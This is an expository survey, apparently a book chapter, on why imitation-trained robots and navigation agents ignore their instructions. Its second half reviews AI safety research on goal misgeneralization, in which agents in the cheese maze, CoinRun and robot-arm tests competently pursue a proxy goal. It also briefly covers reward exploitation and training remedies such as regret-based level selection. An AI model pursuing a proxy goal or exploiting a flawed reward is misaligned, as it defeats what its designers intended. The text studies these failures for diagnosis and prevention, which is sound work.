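Most of the agents in this section learn by imitation. Training adjusts the network to lower a number called the loss, which measures how far its predicted actions are from the expert's. The loss does not separately reward using the goal, so training encourages the network to use it only if doing so improves the predictions.

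### What the goal is worth in training

Information theory provides a measure of that improvement. The entropy *H* of an outcome is the uncertainty about it in bits: one bit for a fair coin toss, zero for a certainty. The conditional mutual information between the action *a* and the goal *g*, given the observation *o*, is

$$I(a; g \mid o) = H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, g).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the expert's action given only the observation. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the goal is also given. With cross-entropy, the most common loss, the two terms are also the lowest average losses that a network can reach without the goal and with it, so their difference is the most that using the goal can reduce the training loss.

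Suppose every training route is 100 steps long and passes ten junctions. In the corridors between them, the right action is always to go forward. At each junction, the goal determines whether the robot should go straight or take a side turning. At any given junction, 90% of the routes go straight.

A policy without the goal can simply go straight every time. It gets all 90 corridor steps right and nine of the ten junctions on average, so 99% of its actions match the expert's. The goal is worth nothing in the corridors. At a junction it is worth

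$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

which comes to about 0.047 bits per step over the whole route. By comparison, a network that considers forward, left and right equally likely starts with a loss of 1.58 bits per step. It can eliminate 97% of that loss without the goal, by learning to expect "forward" in corridors and to give it a 90% chance at junctions.

The goal affects success rate far more than action accuracy. The policy that always goes straight completes a route only if straight is correct at all ten junctions. If the junctions are independent, the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Using the goal correctly would therefore raise action accuracy by one percentage point and success rate by about 65. If every route had exactly one turn, the same policy would still get 99% of its actions right but would never arrive.

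The best possible policy still uses the goal, because 0.047 bits is more than zero, and a large network trained on enough varied routes should eventually learn to use it. But the pressure to do so is weak, and a network with limited data may find easier ways to lower the loss, such as memorising which way the routes went in each training building or, as on R2R, which actions usually follow one another.

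The formula can also describe a trained agent if *a* stands for the agent's actions instead of the expert's. Its value is zero for an agent that ignores the goal, however informative the goals in the training data were.

### Scenes that give the goal away

In the junction example the goal is hard to guess but seldom matters. In many robot datasets the goal matters at every step, but the scene gives it away. *LangForce* expresses this as a bound:

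$$I(a; g \mid o) \le H(g \mid o).$$

A goal can help a network predict the action only to the extent that the network can't already infer the goal from the scene. If every recorded scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction to open the cabinet, the instruction adds almost no information. This is how a robot arm trained without instructions could nearly match one trained with them on RoboCasa.

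The *LangForce* team also trained a model with and without instructions on two large collections of real robot recordings. The loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without, which the researchers regard as comparable. In simulated scenes that looked quite different from the recordings, the version trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the standard version, trained with them, succeeded in 55.2% of episodes. As in the junction example, a modest difference in loss accompanied a very large difference in behaviour. The result also counts against the team's broader claim that standard training produces models that ignore language, because the instructions evidently helped this standard model a lot.

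### Adding the instructions nobody gave

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term posterior collapse for a policy that learns to ignore language and infers its task from what it sees. The term comes from research on variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a short code and rebuild the data from it. The part that rebuilds the data can learn to ignore the code. To counter the problem in navigation, *CAST* adds training examples that pair the same view with several instructions, each requiring a different movement.

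Recorded drives contain only one continuation from each view, so the researchers had to invent the others. They started with recordings of wheeled robots, which included no instructions, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large vision-language model, to write instructions that fit each drive. They then cut the drives into segments wherever the robot turned sharply. At each cut, Gemini generated other things the robot could have done, such as heading for a door on the left, and a simple command for each, such as "turn left".

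A second, smaller policy turned those commands into movements. It accepted only six commands, including "go forward" and "stop". The researchers had derived its training commands from the recorded movements, so each command predicted the action well, and training encouraged the policy to use it. The policy produced 86,000 short alternative endings, which the researchers added to the original drives.

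Their justification uses the same measure as the junction example. Let *c* be the simple command that matches a movement. The argument assumes that the instruction affects *c* only through the movement *a*. There are two ways to split up what the instruction reveals about *a* and *c* together:

$$I(a; g \mid o) + I(c; g \mid a, o) = I(c; g \mid o) + I(a; g \mid c, o)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because anyone who knows the movement already knows the command. The last term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

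$$I(a; g \mid o) \ge I(c; g \mid o) = H(c \mid o) - H(c \mid g, o).$$

A dataset can raise this lower bound by including more varied commands for each view, which increases the first term, or by using instructions that make clear which command applies, which reduces the second. At the junctions in the example, the bound would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit if researchers added enough alternatives to make going straight and turning equally common, and if the instructions matched the movements. If 30% of the instructions described the wrong movement, the bound would fall to 0.12 bits.

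Eleven people checked 440 of the real labels and judged about 60% of the descriptions of recorded drives and 70% of the invented alternatives to be correct. Most of the errors concerned how the movement related to the surroundings. For example, an alternative ending might run into something. Such errors probably destroy less information than confusing left with right.

The derivation establishes how much information the data contain. Glossop and colleagues have to assume that a network trained on more informative data will follow language better, and they describe the link between their method and the formula as heuristic. Their caution is justified because mutual information measures any dependence of the actions on the words. An agent that always turned right when told "left" and left when told "right" would score as high as an obedient one, and so would the wall-colour agent, for which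 "bed" meant a green room.

### Twenty-seven tasks on a real robot

Glossop and colleagues tested the assumption with a small wheeled robot in office hallways, a kitchen area and a public park. They trained the same network twice, once on the recorded drives with Gemini's descriptions and once with the invented alternatives added. Each version attempted each of 27 tasks five times. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

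| Kind of task | With alternatives | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object, such as an orange chair | 24 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Keep moving along or between things, such as a glass wall | 27 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Go to a place described by its position, such as the left of a pole | 17 of 45 | 14 of 45 |
| All tasks | 68 of 135 | 23 of 135 |

The researchers report a gain of 27%, but their counts for the individual tasks give success rates of 50% and 17%, a difference of 33 percentage points. The improvement is large either way, and it must have come from the added pairs of instructions and movements, because the alternatives contained no new driving or images. The small command-following policy can't explain the improvement by itself, since it succeeded only 26 times when an off-the-shelf vision-language model chose its commands during the test.

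The version without alternatives drove competently but tended to ignore where it was told to go. Glossop and colleagues say it could still succeed at tasks where avoiding obstacles was enough to put the robot in the right place, such as moving between rows of chairs. But it succeeded at that task in only one of five attempts. Ten of its 23 successes came from passing to the left of a pillar and passing to the right of it, two tasks it never failed. The version with alternatives succeeded in one of five attempts at each of those two tasks.

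Avoiding obstacles would explain those ten successes only if the robot's starting position favoured the correct side each time. From a single starting position, a robot that ignored the words would go the same way under both instructions and fail one of them. The standard version may therefore have responded to "left" and "right" in that spot, even though it ignored most other instructions.

The method also never teaches the network what the robot would see after taking one of the invented turns, and more labels won't fix that. This may be why the improved version performed worse when a person walked in front of the robot. In one set of six tasks, its success rate fell from 63% to 37% in the morning and from 63% to 43% at night, often because the robot avoided the person and did not return to its task.

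### A separate branch for each command

An older solution changes the network instead of the data. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) trained networks to steer a car from camera images. During the recorded training drives, the human driver pressed a button before each intersection to indicate whether they planned to turn left, turn right or go straight. A fourth command meant "follow the road".

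Their first design fed the command into the network alongside the image. Nothing forced the network to take the command into account, so they also built a version in which the command works as a switch:

$$\text{action} = A_g\big(J(o)\big)$$

*J* is a shared part that processes the camera image and the car's speed. Its output goes to four separate branches, and the command *g* determines which one controls the car. Each branch trains only on the steps that the driver recorded under its command. The "turn right" branch has no left turns in its training data, so even a crude habit it learns will be to turn right. For both designs, the researchers also put equal numbers of examples of each command into every round of training, which prevents examples of ordinary road-following from outnumbering the turns.

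In the simulated town used for training, the branched network completed 88% of trips and the plain one 78%. In a new town the figures were 64% and 52%. On a one-fifth-scale truck driving through a residential area, the plain network missed 11.1% of its turns and the branched one missed none. The branches helped, but the plain network was also using its commands, since a network that received no command completed only 20% of trips in the training town.

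That last network drove 5.76 km between infractions in the training town, compared with 2.34 km for the branched network. Codevilla and colleagues explain that it could take the simpler route at every intersection because it didn't have to reach a particular destination. A measure of clean driving would therefore have favoured this network, even though it received no information about its destination.

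They also tried replacing the command with an arrow pointing to the destination. This network completed 24% of trips in the training town, hardly more than the network with no goal. It did poorly because it used the arrow badly rather than ignoring it. It tended to leave the road to try to drive straight to the destination.

Branches suit a short, fixed list of commands, because no network could have a branch for every sentence like "walk past the piano and stop by the bed". A branched network also needs a separate system to decide when to give each command, which in the simulated trips was a route planner. The network can be very responsive to "left" even if the planner misinterprets the person's instructions.

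### Hiding the goal on purpose

A robot should sometimes move without a goal, for example when it has a photograph of a place whose location is unknown. In *NoMaD*, Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained one network both to explore and to reach the place in a photograph. They hid the photograph from the rest of the network in a random half of the training examples. In those examples, the network learned to predict a sensible route from the camera images alone, and in the others it learned to predict a route to the goal. At test time, the operator chooses between exploring and heading for the goal by hiding or showing the photograph.

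When the goal is hidden, the training data for a junction include both left and right turns. A network that must give a single best estimate may average them and steer toward the wall in between. NoMaD avoids this with a diffusion model, which refines random movements into a plausible path in ten steps, so different random starts can produce different paths. In the researchers' examples, the predicted paths split between the available directions when the goal was hidden and narrowed to one direction when the robot received a photograph of the goal.

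The combined network succeeded in 98% of exploration trials and 92% of trials with a goal, matching two networks that each specialised in one of these tasks. Masking the goal would not have been enough by itself. In their main comparison, Sridhar and colleagues applied the same masking to a network that makes a single estimate. It succeeded in only 50% of exploration trials and 30% of navigation trials, compared with 98% and 90% for NoMaD.

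NoMaD's operator can make it ignore the goal because, unlike most trained agents, it was often given a blank goal in training as a signal to explore. Part of its loss also depends on estimating the distance to the goal, so training further encourages use of the goal photograph when it is available.

### Robot arms that follow the scene

Robot arms show the problem more clearly, because researchers can easily change what is on a table. Glossop and colleagues also applied their method to an arm. With only the relevant objects on the table, the arm trained with invented alternatives succeeded in 35 of 60 trials, and the standard arm succeeded in 32. When the researchers added objects that made other tasks possible, the first arm still succeeded in 35 trials, but the standard arm fell to 19. The standard arm's weakness with language showed only when it could no longer infer the task from the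 objects on the table.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the instructions from three trained models at test time. With instructions, the models had succeeded in 94% to 97% of episodes in the familiar scenes of the LIBERO benchmarks. Without them, they still succeeded in 69.1%, 51.7% and 18.5%. The researchers then asked for a different, feasible task in similar scenes. One of the models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, completed the new task in 13.2% of episodes and the old one in 60.9%. On one group of tasks, removing the object used in the old task doubled the three models' average success rate from 20% to 40%, which shows that the familiar object had been distracting them from tasks they could often do.

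The masking that worked for NoMaD did harm in this setting. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with the instruction missing at random and combined this with guidance, which computes an action with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. With guidance, the arm touched the correct object in 52.0% of episodes on one group of new requests after ordinary training, and in 9.5% after training with missing instructions. Differences in the training data probably explain why masking worked for NoMaD but not here. NoMaD's recordings show robots going several ways from similar junctions, so training without a goal teaches the network that several routes are possible. When every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, training without an instruction teaches the network to do that task whatever the instruction.

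### Words that trigger a memorised movement

A robot arm can also rely too much on the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models a familiar scene and asked for an object other than the usual one. Three models went to the usual place nearly every time. The other three, π0.5 and two closely related models, changed direction when the instruction changed, but in 545 of 600 episodes they reached for the place where the requested object had been in training. They reached for the object's actual location in two episodes.

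*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that mirrors the junction example. It points out that each instruction in such datasets usually comes with one narrow family of movements. A network that finds the named object and one that looks up the usual movement for the sentence then fit the demonstrations equally well, so the loss doesn't favor either. In the notation used above, the small quantity when the network chooses where to reach is now *I*(*a*; *o* | *g*), the information the observation adds about the action once the goal is given.

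Researchers changed the scenes or instructions in 381 trials of π0.5 and classified what the robot arm did. It followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of trials and came close to doing what the change required in 27%. Vision still guided the arm's movement, but not its choice of target. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted the one that now stood in the target's usual place. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift and reached for the wrong object.

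In one test in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model GR00T-N1.6 had learned to associate the single word "red" with a downward movement, and it still moved down when the red object was at the top. It chose the correct object in every trial with "top" or "bottom" in the instruction, but in only 5% of trials with "red" or "blue". Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was responding to the colour words consistently but wrongly.

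Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can depend more on language without following instructions better. They traced two routes by which an instruction affects π0.5's movements. One passes through the part of the network that processes the image, where the object's name helps to locate the object. The other goes directly from the words to the action. When the target was moved to a new place, the arm reached it in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the conflict between the two routes.

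Guidance strengthens both routes. It helped overcome habits tied to the scene in work by Fang and colleagues, but when Zhang and colleagues applied it to moved objects, the average rate of correct reaches fell from 62.6% to 61.1%. For a can of alphabet soup, correct reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the wrong reaches went to the butter now in the soup's old place.

Chen and colleagues propose showing the network the same instruction in different scenes that require different movements, much as varied mazes can teach an agent to look for the cheese. This is the counterpart of inventing new instructions for the same view. Varying the scenes raised a real robot arm's success with objects in new positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with 400 demonstrations in either case. The scenes also have to look different. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored some simulated scenes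 from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. The network could no longer rely on the instruction and could not tell the scenes apart, and its success rate on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

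## When an ignored goal is also a misgeneralized goal

A robot arm that reaches smoothly for the butter when asked for the soup still has its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. AI safety researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. Some agents that ignore their instructions are examples of it, but the definition excludes many others.

### The definition

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent that learned to maximise a reward *R* and then acts in an environment that differs from training. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets little reward there because it still acts capably but appears to be maximising a different reward, *R′*. In their cheese maze, the agent is rewarded for reaching the cheese (*R*) but behaves as if it were rewarded for reaching the upper right corner (*R′*).

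To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path. On one explanation, the path came from something that pursues a reward. On the other, it came from what they call a device, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. The probability of a path *τ* under each explanation is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

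where *η* is the weight given in advance to each possible reward *R* or device *d*. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and *p*ₐgₜ is on average larger than *p*dₑᵥ.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted paths in a small grid. They calculated a 99.99% chance that a path leading straight to the goal's former location came from a reward-pursuing agent, and a 7% chance for a path that wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorised route. The method separated the two failures as intended, but the calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so the researchers had to infer their trained agents' goal from behaviour.

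*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any learning system, including one that learns by imitation. It adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. A system counts as capable of a task if a little further tuning would be enough for it to do the task well.

In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and scored worse than it would have by moving at random. This counts as goal misgeneralization because the agent could still move around and keep up with a partner. The agent also failed when the researchers flipped its view instead, but they classed that failure as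 incompetence.

The definition also excludes failures caused by a wrong reward. An agent that misgeneralizes its goal scores badly on a correct reward, whereas one that exploits a flawed reward scores highly while doing something its designers did not want. On R2R, the usual reward depends only on reaching the destination, so an agent that skips the described route and goes straight there scores perfectly. If its designers wanted it to follow the route, they chose the wrong reward.

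Separating wrong goals from incompetence matters because the usual remedies for incompetence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with learned models of the world and the reward. A more accurate world model should make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

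### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues produced the failure in several simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

They then asked whether the agent was ignoring the coin completely. For comparison, they estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Their agent hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so it seems to have had a slight tendency to collect it.

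It was also unclear which goal the agent had learned instead, since every level ends at a wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right every time, which fits a goal of moving right better than a goal of reaching the wall. But the network also had a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic had learned a different proxy for the coin, and gave its highest values to positions at the wall.

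In the cheese maze, the researchers varied how far the cheese could be from the corner by placing it at random within a region that they widened from size 1, the corner itself, to size 16. Agents trained with wider regions found cheese in other parts of the maze more often. But the agents continued to use the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

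A proxy can also be a step toward the real goal. In another maze, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

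Langosco and colleagues designed these games so that a proxy would work in training and fail afterwards. The results show that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in environments that weren't designed to cause it.

### From a strong baseline to a wrong goal

The unimodal baselines might suggest that nobody needs to arrange it, because ordinary navigation benchmarks already make the goal unnecessary. That argument has four premises:

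1. If an agent can succeed without the goal, the goal was redundant in training.
2. If the goal was redundant, several policies did equally well in training, and some of them do not use it.
3. Training may select one of the policies that do not use it.
4. That policy stays competent in new situations, where the goal calls for something else.

Together, these premises would imply that an agent could competently do the wrong thing after training on a correct reward. But the evidence for them comes from different systems and is much stronger for some than for others.

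### Was the goal redundant?

The ignored goal in the cheese maze was also a misgeneralized goal. An agent that always went to the corner collected the full reward in every training episode, so nothing in training could have taught it that reaching the corner was not the goal.

The instructions in R2R are far from redundant. The agent that Thomason and colleagues trained without instructions succeeded on at most 30.6% of the routes in the training buildings. Some of its failures may be due to poor navigation, but many must be cases where the instruction would have helped. Its score looked impressive because it was close to that of the full agent, which was also weak. This near tie shows that the full agent got little out of its instructions. To show that the instructions were redundant, an agent without them would have to come close to the best possible score.

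A robot arm can sometimes succeed without instructions, but this depends on the benchmark, even when the robot and model are the same. When Fang and colleagues removed the instructions from a model called OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate on the LIBERO-Object benchmark only fell from 98.4% to 98.2%. On LIBERO-Goal, where many tasks share one scene, it fell from 97.9% to 10.0%.

### Equally good policies

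If the goal is completely redundant, then almost by definition some policies that ignore it do as well as any that use it. In most real data the goal is only nearly redundant, so it is more useful to ask what happens in that case.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) answer this with a short proof in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They divide training levels, such as individual mazes, into two groups. In a non-distinguishing level, for instance a maze with the cheese in the corner, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, a policy that is best for the proxy can score more than some amount *C* below the best score on the true goal.

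Let *α* be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale the reward so that the score in each level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most *α*. Real training never finds exactly the best policy. If it can end with any policy within *ε* of the best, and *α* ≤ *ε*, it can end with this one. After training, if a share *β* of the levels are distinguishing, the same policy can lose more than *βC*.

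Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes and 95% of later ones, and missing it lowers the mouse's reward by more than 0.8. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses an average of at most 0.01 per maze in training, which would be easy to overlook, but more than 0.76 per maze later.

So the goal does not have to be completely redundant for the argument to work. But the proof shows only that a bad policy can pass, and a good policy would pass too.

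### Which policy training selects

Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often. Keys are an example of the second kind, since the agent reaches a key before it can open a chest. The corner of a maze is probably also easier to learn than the appearance of cheese.

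It is hard to predict exactly which feature of a goal an agent will follow. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour instead of shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result, then found that changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training, could switch the preference to shape. It traced the behaviour to which of the image's three colour channels the agent used to detect the goal, which was arbitrary.

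In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained over 100 maze agents, offered them pairs of unfamiliar objects, and found more consistent patterns. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow-gem result. Preferences learned in a first round of training also tended to persist after a second round with a different target. If navigation agents behave similarly, an early habit of following typical routes might survive later training on instructions, though these maze experiments did not train agents with instructions.

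Direct evidence shows that training often selects navigation policies that do use the goal. For example, the R2R agent lost more than two thirds of its successes when Jain and colleagues removed its instructions. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels also greatly reduced the CoinRun agent's failure. The premise is therefore justified only with the wording "may select".

### Competence without a destination

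The argument's last premise is its weakest. Many agents that ignore the specified goal do nothing well enough for it to make sense to ask what other goal they are pursuing.

In R2R's unseen buildings, the agent with sight but no instruction beat the untrained program that walks in a random direction by only 0.3 percentage points under teacher forcing. That program is close to what Langosco and colleagues mean by a device, so there is little reason to describe a trained agent that barely beats it as competently pursuing another goal.

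Results from the continuous version of the benchmark partly answer this objection, because the agent that Krantz and colleagues trained without instructions had learned a real skill. It succeeded far more often than a scripted walk and covered about 7.3 metres per episode, against 3.7 for the scripted walk, which tended to get stuck on obstacles.

But the agents' skill seems to be moving through buildings. The goal-free agent stopped an average of 9.0 metres from the goal, hardly closer than a program that chose its actions at random (9.5 metres). The agent with instructions did little better, at 8.9 metres. Almost any behaviour fits some goal if the description is loose enough, such as "walk a typical route" for the goal-free agent. To show that the agent had a different destination, researchers would need to identify something it headed for, move that thing, and see whether the agent followed.

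Thomason and colleagues' kitchen results have the opposite problem. The definition requires an agent to stay competent when its situation changes, but the agent that wasn't given the question lost most of its competence outside the kitchens it had learned to navigate. Its success rate fell from 35.6% in those kitchens to 7.5% in new ones.

The goal-free baselines also don't meet the condition that Shah and colleagues added, because an agent that never receives the instruction can't be capable of following it, however well it moves. At most, these baselines give reason to suspect that an agent that does receive the instruction might have learned to ignore it.

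Some agents of that kind move well and ignore their instructions but have no identifiable goal of their own. One example is the robot that Glossop and colleagues trained without invented alternatives. They note that recordings of navigating robots tend toward generic behaviour. A robot that has learned to keep going and avoid obstacles ignores its goal but has not replaced it with another destination.

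### Robot arms that finish the old task

The robot arms that Fang and colleagues tested come much closer to the definition, because the researchers could see what the arms did instead of the requested task. When they requested a new task in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT carried it out in 0.4% of episodes and completed the old training task in 78.6%. Picking up the wrong object and putting it where the old task required takes as much skill as the new task would, so it would be hard to attribute these failures to clumsiness.

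Fang and colleagues in effect tested whether the models were capable of the new tasks by removing the old task's object from the scene. On the same set of new requests, π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it could do many of the tasks it had been failing, which satisfies the stricter condition. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%. It clearly did the wrong task competently, but it may have been unable to do most of the new ones, in which case Shah and colleagues' definition would exclude those failures.

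These models learned from demonstrations rather than a reward, so they fit the broader definition more naturally than the original one. The demonstrations were correct because the arm did what the instruction requested in each training scene.

The wall-colour agent that Hoftijzer and colleagues trained is the navigation agent that best fits goal misgeneralization, since it apparently headed for the colour that had marked the right room in training. Its reward was correct, and it could still find its way through new layouts.

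### An agent with no goal input

Another objection to using the maze experiments as evidence about instructions is that the mouse was never told where to go. The cheese was only an object it could see, so the mouse did not disobey an instruction by ignoring it.

The mouse still satisfies the definition, which refers to rewards and behaviour but not goal inputs. The mathematics is also the same in both cases. If *c* is the position of the cheese and *o* is everything else the mouse observes, its policy is π(*a* | *o*, *c*). A mouse that always runs to the corner has the same policy for every *c*, just as a goal-insensitive agent has the same policy for every instruction.

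In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and their choices were often inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment can act as an unintended goal input.

The objection does limit what the maze results can predict. An instruction usually changes between episodes, and the correct destination changes with it, so training has many chances to penalise an agent that ignores the instruction. Training in the original cheese maze had no such chances because the cheese was always in the corner. The closest equivalent for a robot given instructions is a dataset with only one task per scene.

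### Which kinds of ignoring qualify

Whether a goal is dispensable is a property of the benchmark, so a dispensable goal can't be a misgeneralized goal. A dispensable goal only means that training on that benchmark might fail to penalise a bad policy.

A goal-insensitive agent has a misgeneralized goal if it competently pursues something else and fails for that reason, as the mouse does. A frontier explorer ignores the target's name while it searches, but it doesn't qualify because it still goes to the right object after seeing it. An agent that drives well with no particular destination doesn't qualify either.

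An agent that uses only part of the specified goal may or may not have misgeneralized. The R2R agents that ignored "left" and "right" when choosing among whole routes usually still picked the correct one, so on those routes they did not fail by the benchmark's measure. If such an agent learned to stop at the nearest bed, and then did so in a house where the instruction described a different bed, that would be goal misgeneralization. An agent that takes a shortcut because only arrival was rewarded has not misgeneralized, because the fault is in the reward.

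An agent with a proxy goal best fits the definition of goal misgeneralization, but only once the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. Until then, it behaves correctly and earns full reward. Such an agent can still use its goal input. The wall-colour agent used the object's name throughout, as did the arms that reached for the place where the named object used to be. So some agents that misgeneralize their goals will pass any test that only checks whether they respond to the specified goal.

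### How often training must separate the goals

If the danger comes from situations where a proxy works as well as the goal, the obvious remedy is to add training levels where it doesn't, called distinguishing levels here. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds to measure how many are needed: a maze with cheese usually in the top left corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a maze with keys and chests. In each one, they varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

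With the standard method, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, about 10% of the levels had to be distinguishing in the corner maze and in keys and chests, but only about 1% in the dish maze. Below these thresholds, agents still did well in ordinary levels but pursued the proxy when it conflicted with the goal. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough. The threshold evidently depends on the task, so designers can't assume that a few counterexamples will be enough.

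Rare levels have little influence in this method because they contribute little to the average score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing levels by regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here *θ* is a level and *V* is the expected score of a policy in it. If a mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and large when the cheese is elsewhere. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and makes it train on them. In the ideal version, training finds the policy whose regret is smallest against the worst distribution of levels, *Λ*, that the adversary could choose:

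$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would be simpler, but it could select mazes that teach the agent nothing. If the cheese is walled off, every policy scores zero, so an adversary that minimizes the score might keep choosing such mazes. Regret in these mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not favor them.

The researchers prove that this ideal form of training is safe from goal misgeneralization, assuming the agent can see the whole level. One policy could then act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within *ε* of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most *ε* under any distribution of these levels, however common distinguishing levels become after training. If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee is weaker by the amount of regret that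 even the best policy can't avoid.

Practical versions approximate the adversary. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, every version tested prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share random selection needed, and some did so with fewer. When ACCEL could use the exact best score for each level, it was robust in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

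Usually nobody knows the best possible score in a level, so a practical estimate is the highest score the agent has ever achieved there. This worked badly in keys and chests. With ten keys and only three chests, an agent rarely achieves a high score by chance, so the estimated best score stays too low. The agent's estimated regret is then low in exactly the levels where it is collecting useless keys. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than choosing levels at random.

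The method also needs a source of distinguishing levels. If the original distribution contained none, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. The reward must also be reliable in those unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have specified it badly.

For a robot that follows instructions, a distinguishing level would be a scene where the instruction calls for something other than the usual behaviour. Glossop and colleagues invented alternative endings for recorded drives, which serve this purpose, but they added them everywhere instead of looking for the cases with the highest regret. Finding those cases would require a simulator that can run many instructions in the same building and correctly judge whether the robot followed each one.

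## Testing what an agent pursues

A simulator that can run many instructions in one building is also useful after training for testing what an agent pursues. Very different agents can get the same score, so an audit needs more than one test. The table lists five, in the order an auditor might run them.

| Test | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-goal control | Blanks the goal input, or trains another agent without one | What the agent does by default, or how well an agent can do without the goal | Whether the agent uses a goal when it has one |
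| Swap test | Changes the goal and keeps the scene and starting point | Whether the goal affects where the agent goes | What the agent associates with the goal |
| Absent goal | Asks for something that isn't in the scene | Whether the agent acts without a valid goal, and where it ends up | Whether it would follow a valid goal |
| Separating scene | Puts the goal and a suspected proxy in different places | Which of the two the agent follows | Whether it would follow something else instead |
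| Internal inspection | Reads or edits the activity inside the network | Whether information about the goal is there, and whether editing it changes behaviour | Whether other parts of the network also matter |

### Removing the goal

An agent can look purposeful even without a goal. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the robot-arm model π0.5 in 100 simulated scenes. Each scene had six objects of different kinds, and the instruction named the one to pick up. When the researchers left the instruction blank, the arm still reached for an object in every scene and lifted one in 64% of them. If each scene had contained only one object, those lifts would have counted as successes.

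The arm does use its instructions, however. With the normal instruction, it reached the named object in 74% of scenes. When the researchers named a different object in the same scenes, it reached the new one in 72%. An arm that picked at random would reach the named object about one time in six, or somewhat more often if it passed close to several objects. Because the arm has a strong tendency to pick things up, an auditor who tried only the blank instruction might have wrongly concluded that it ignores language.

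### Swapping the goal

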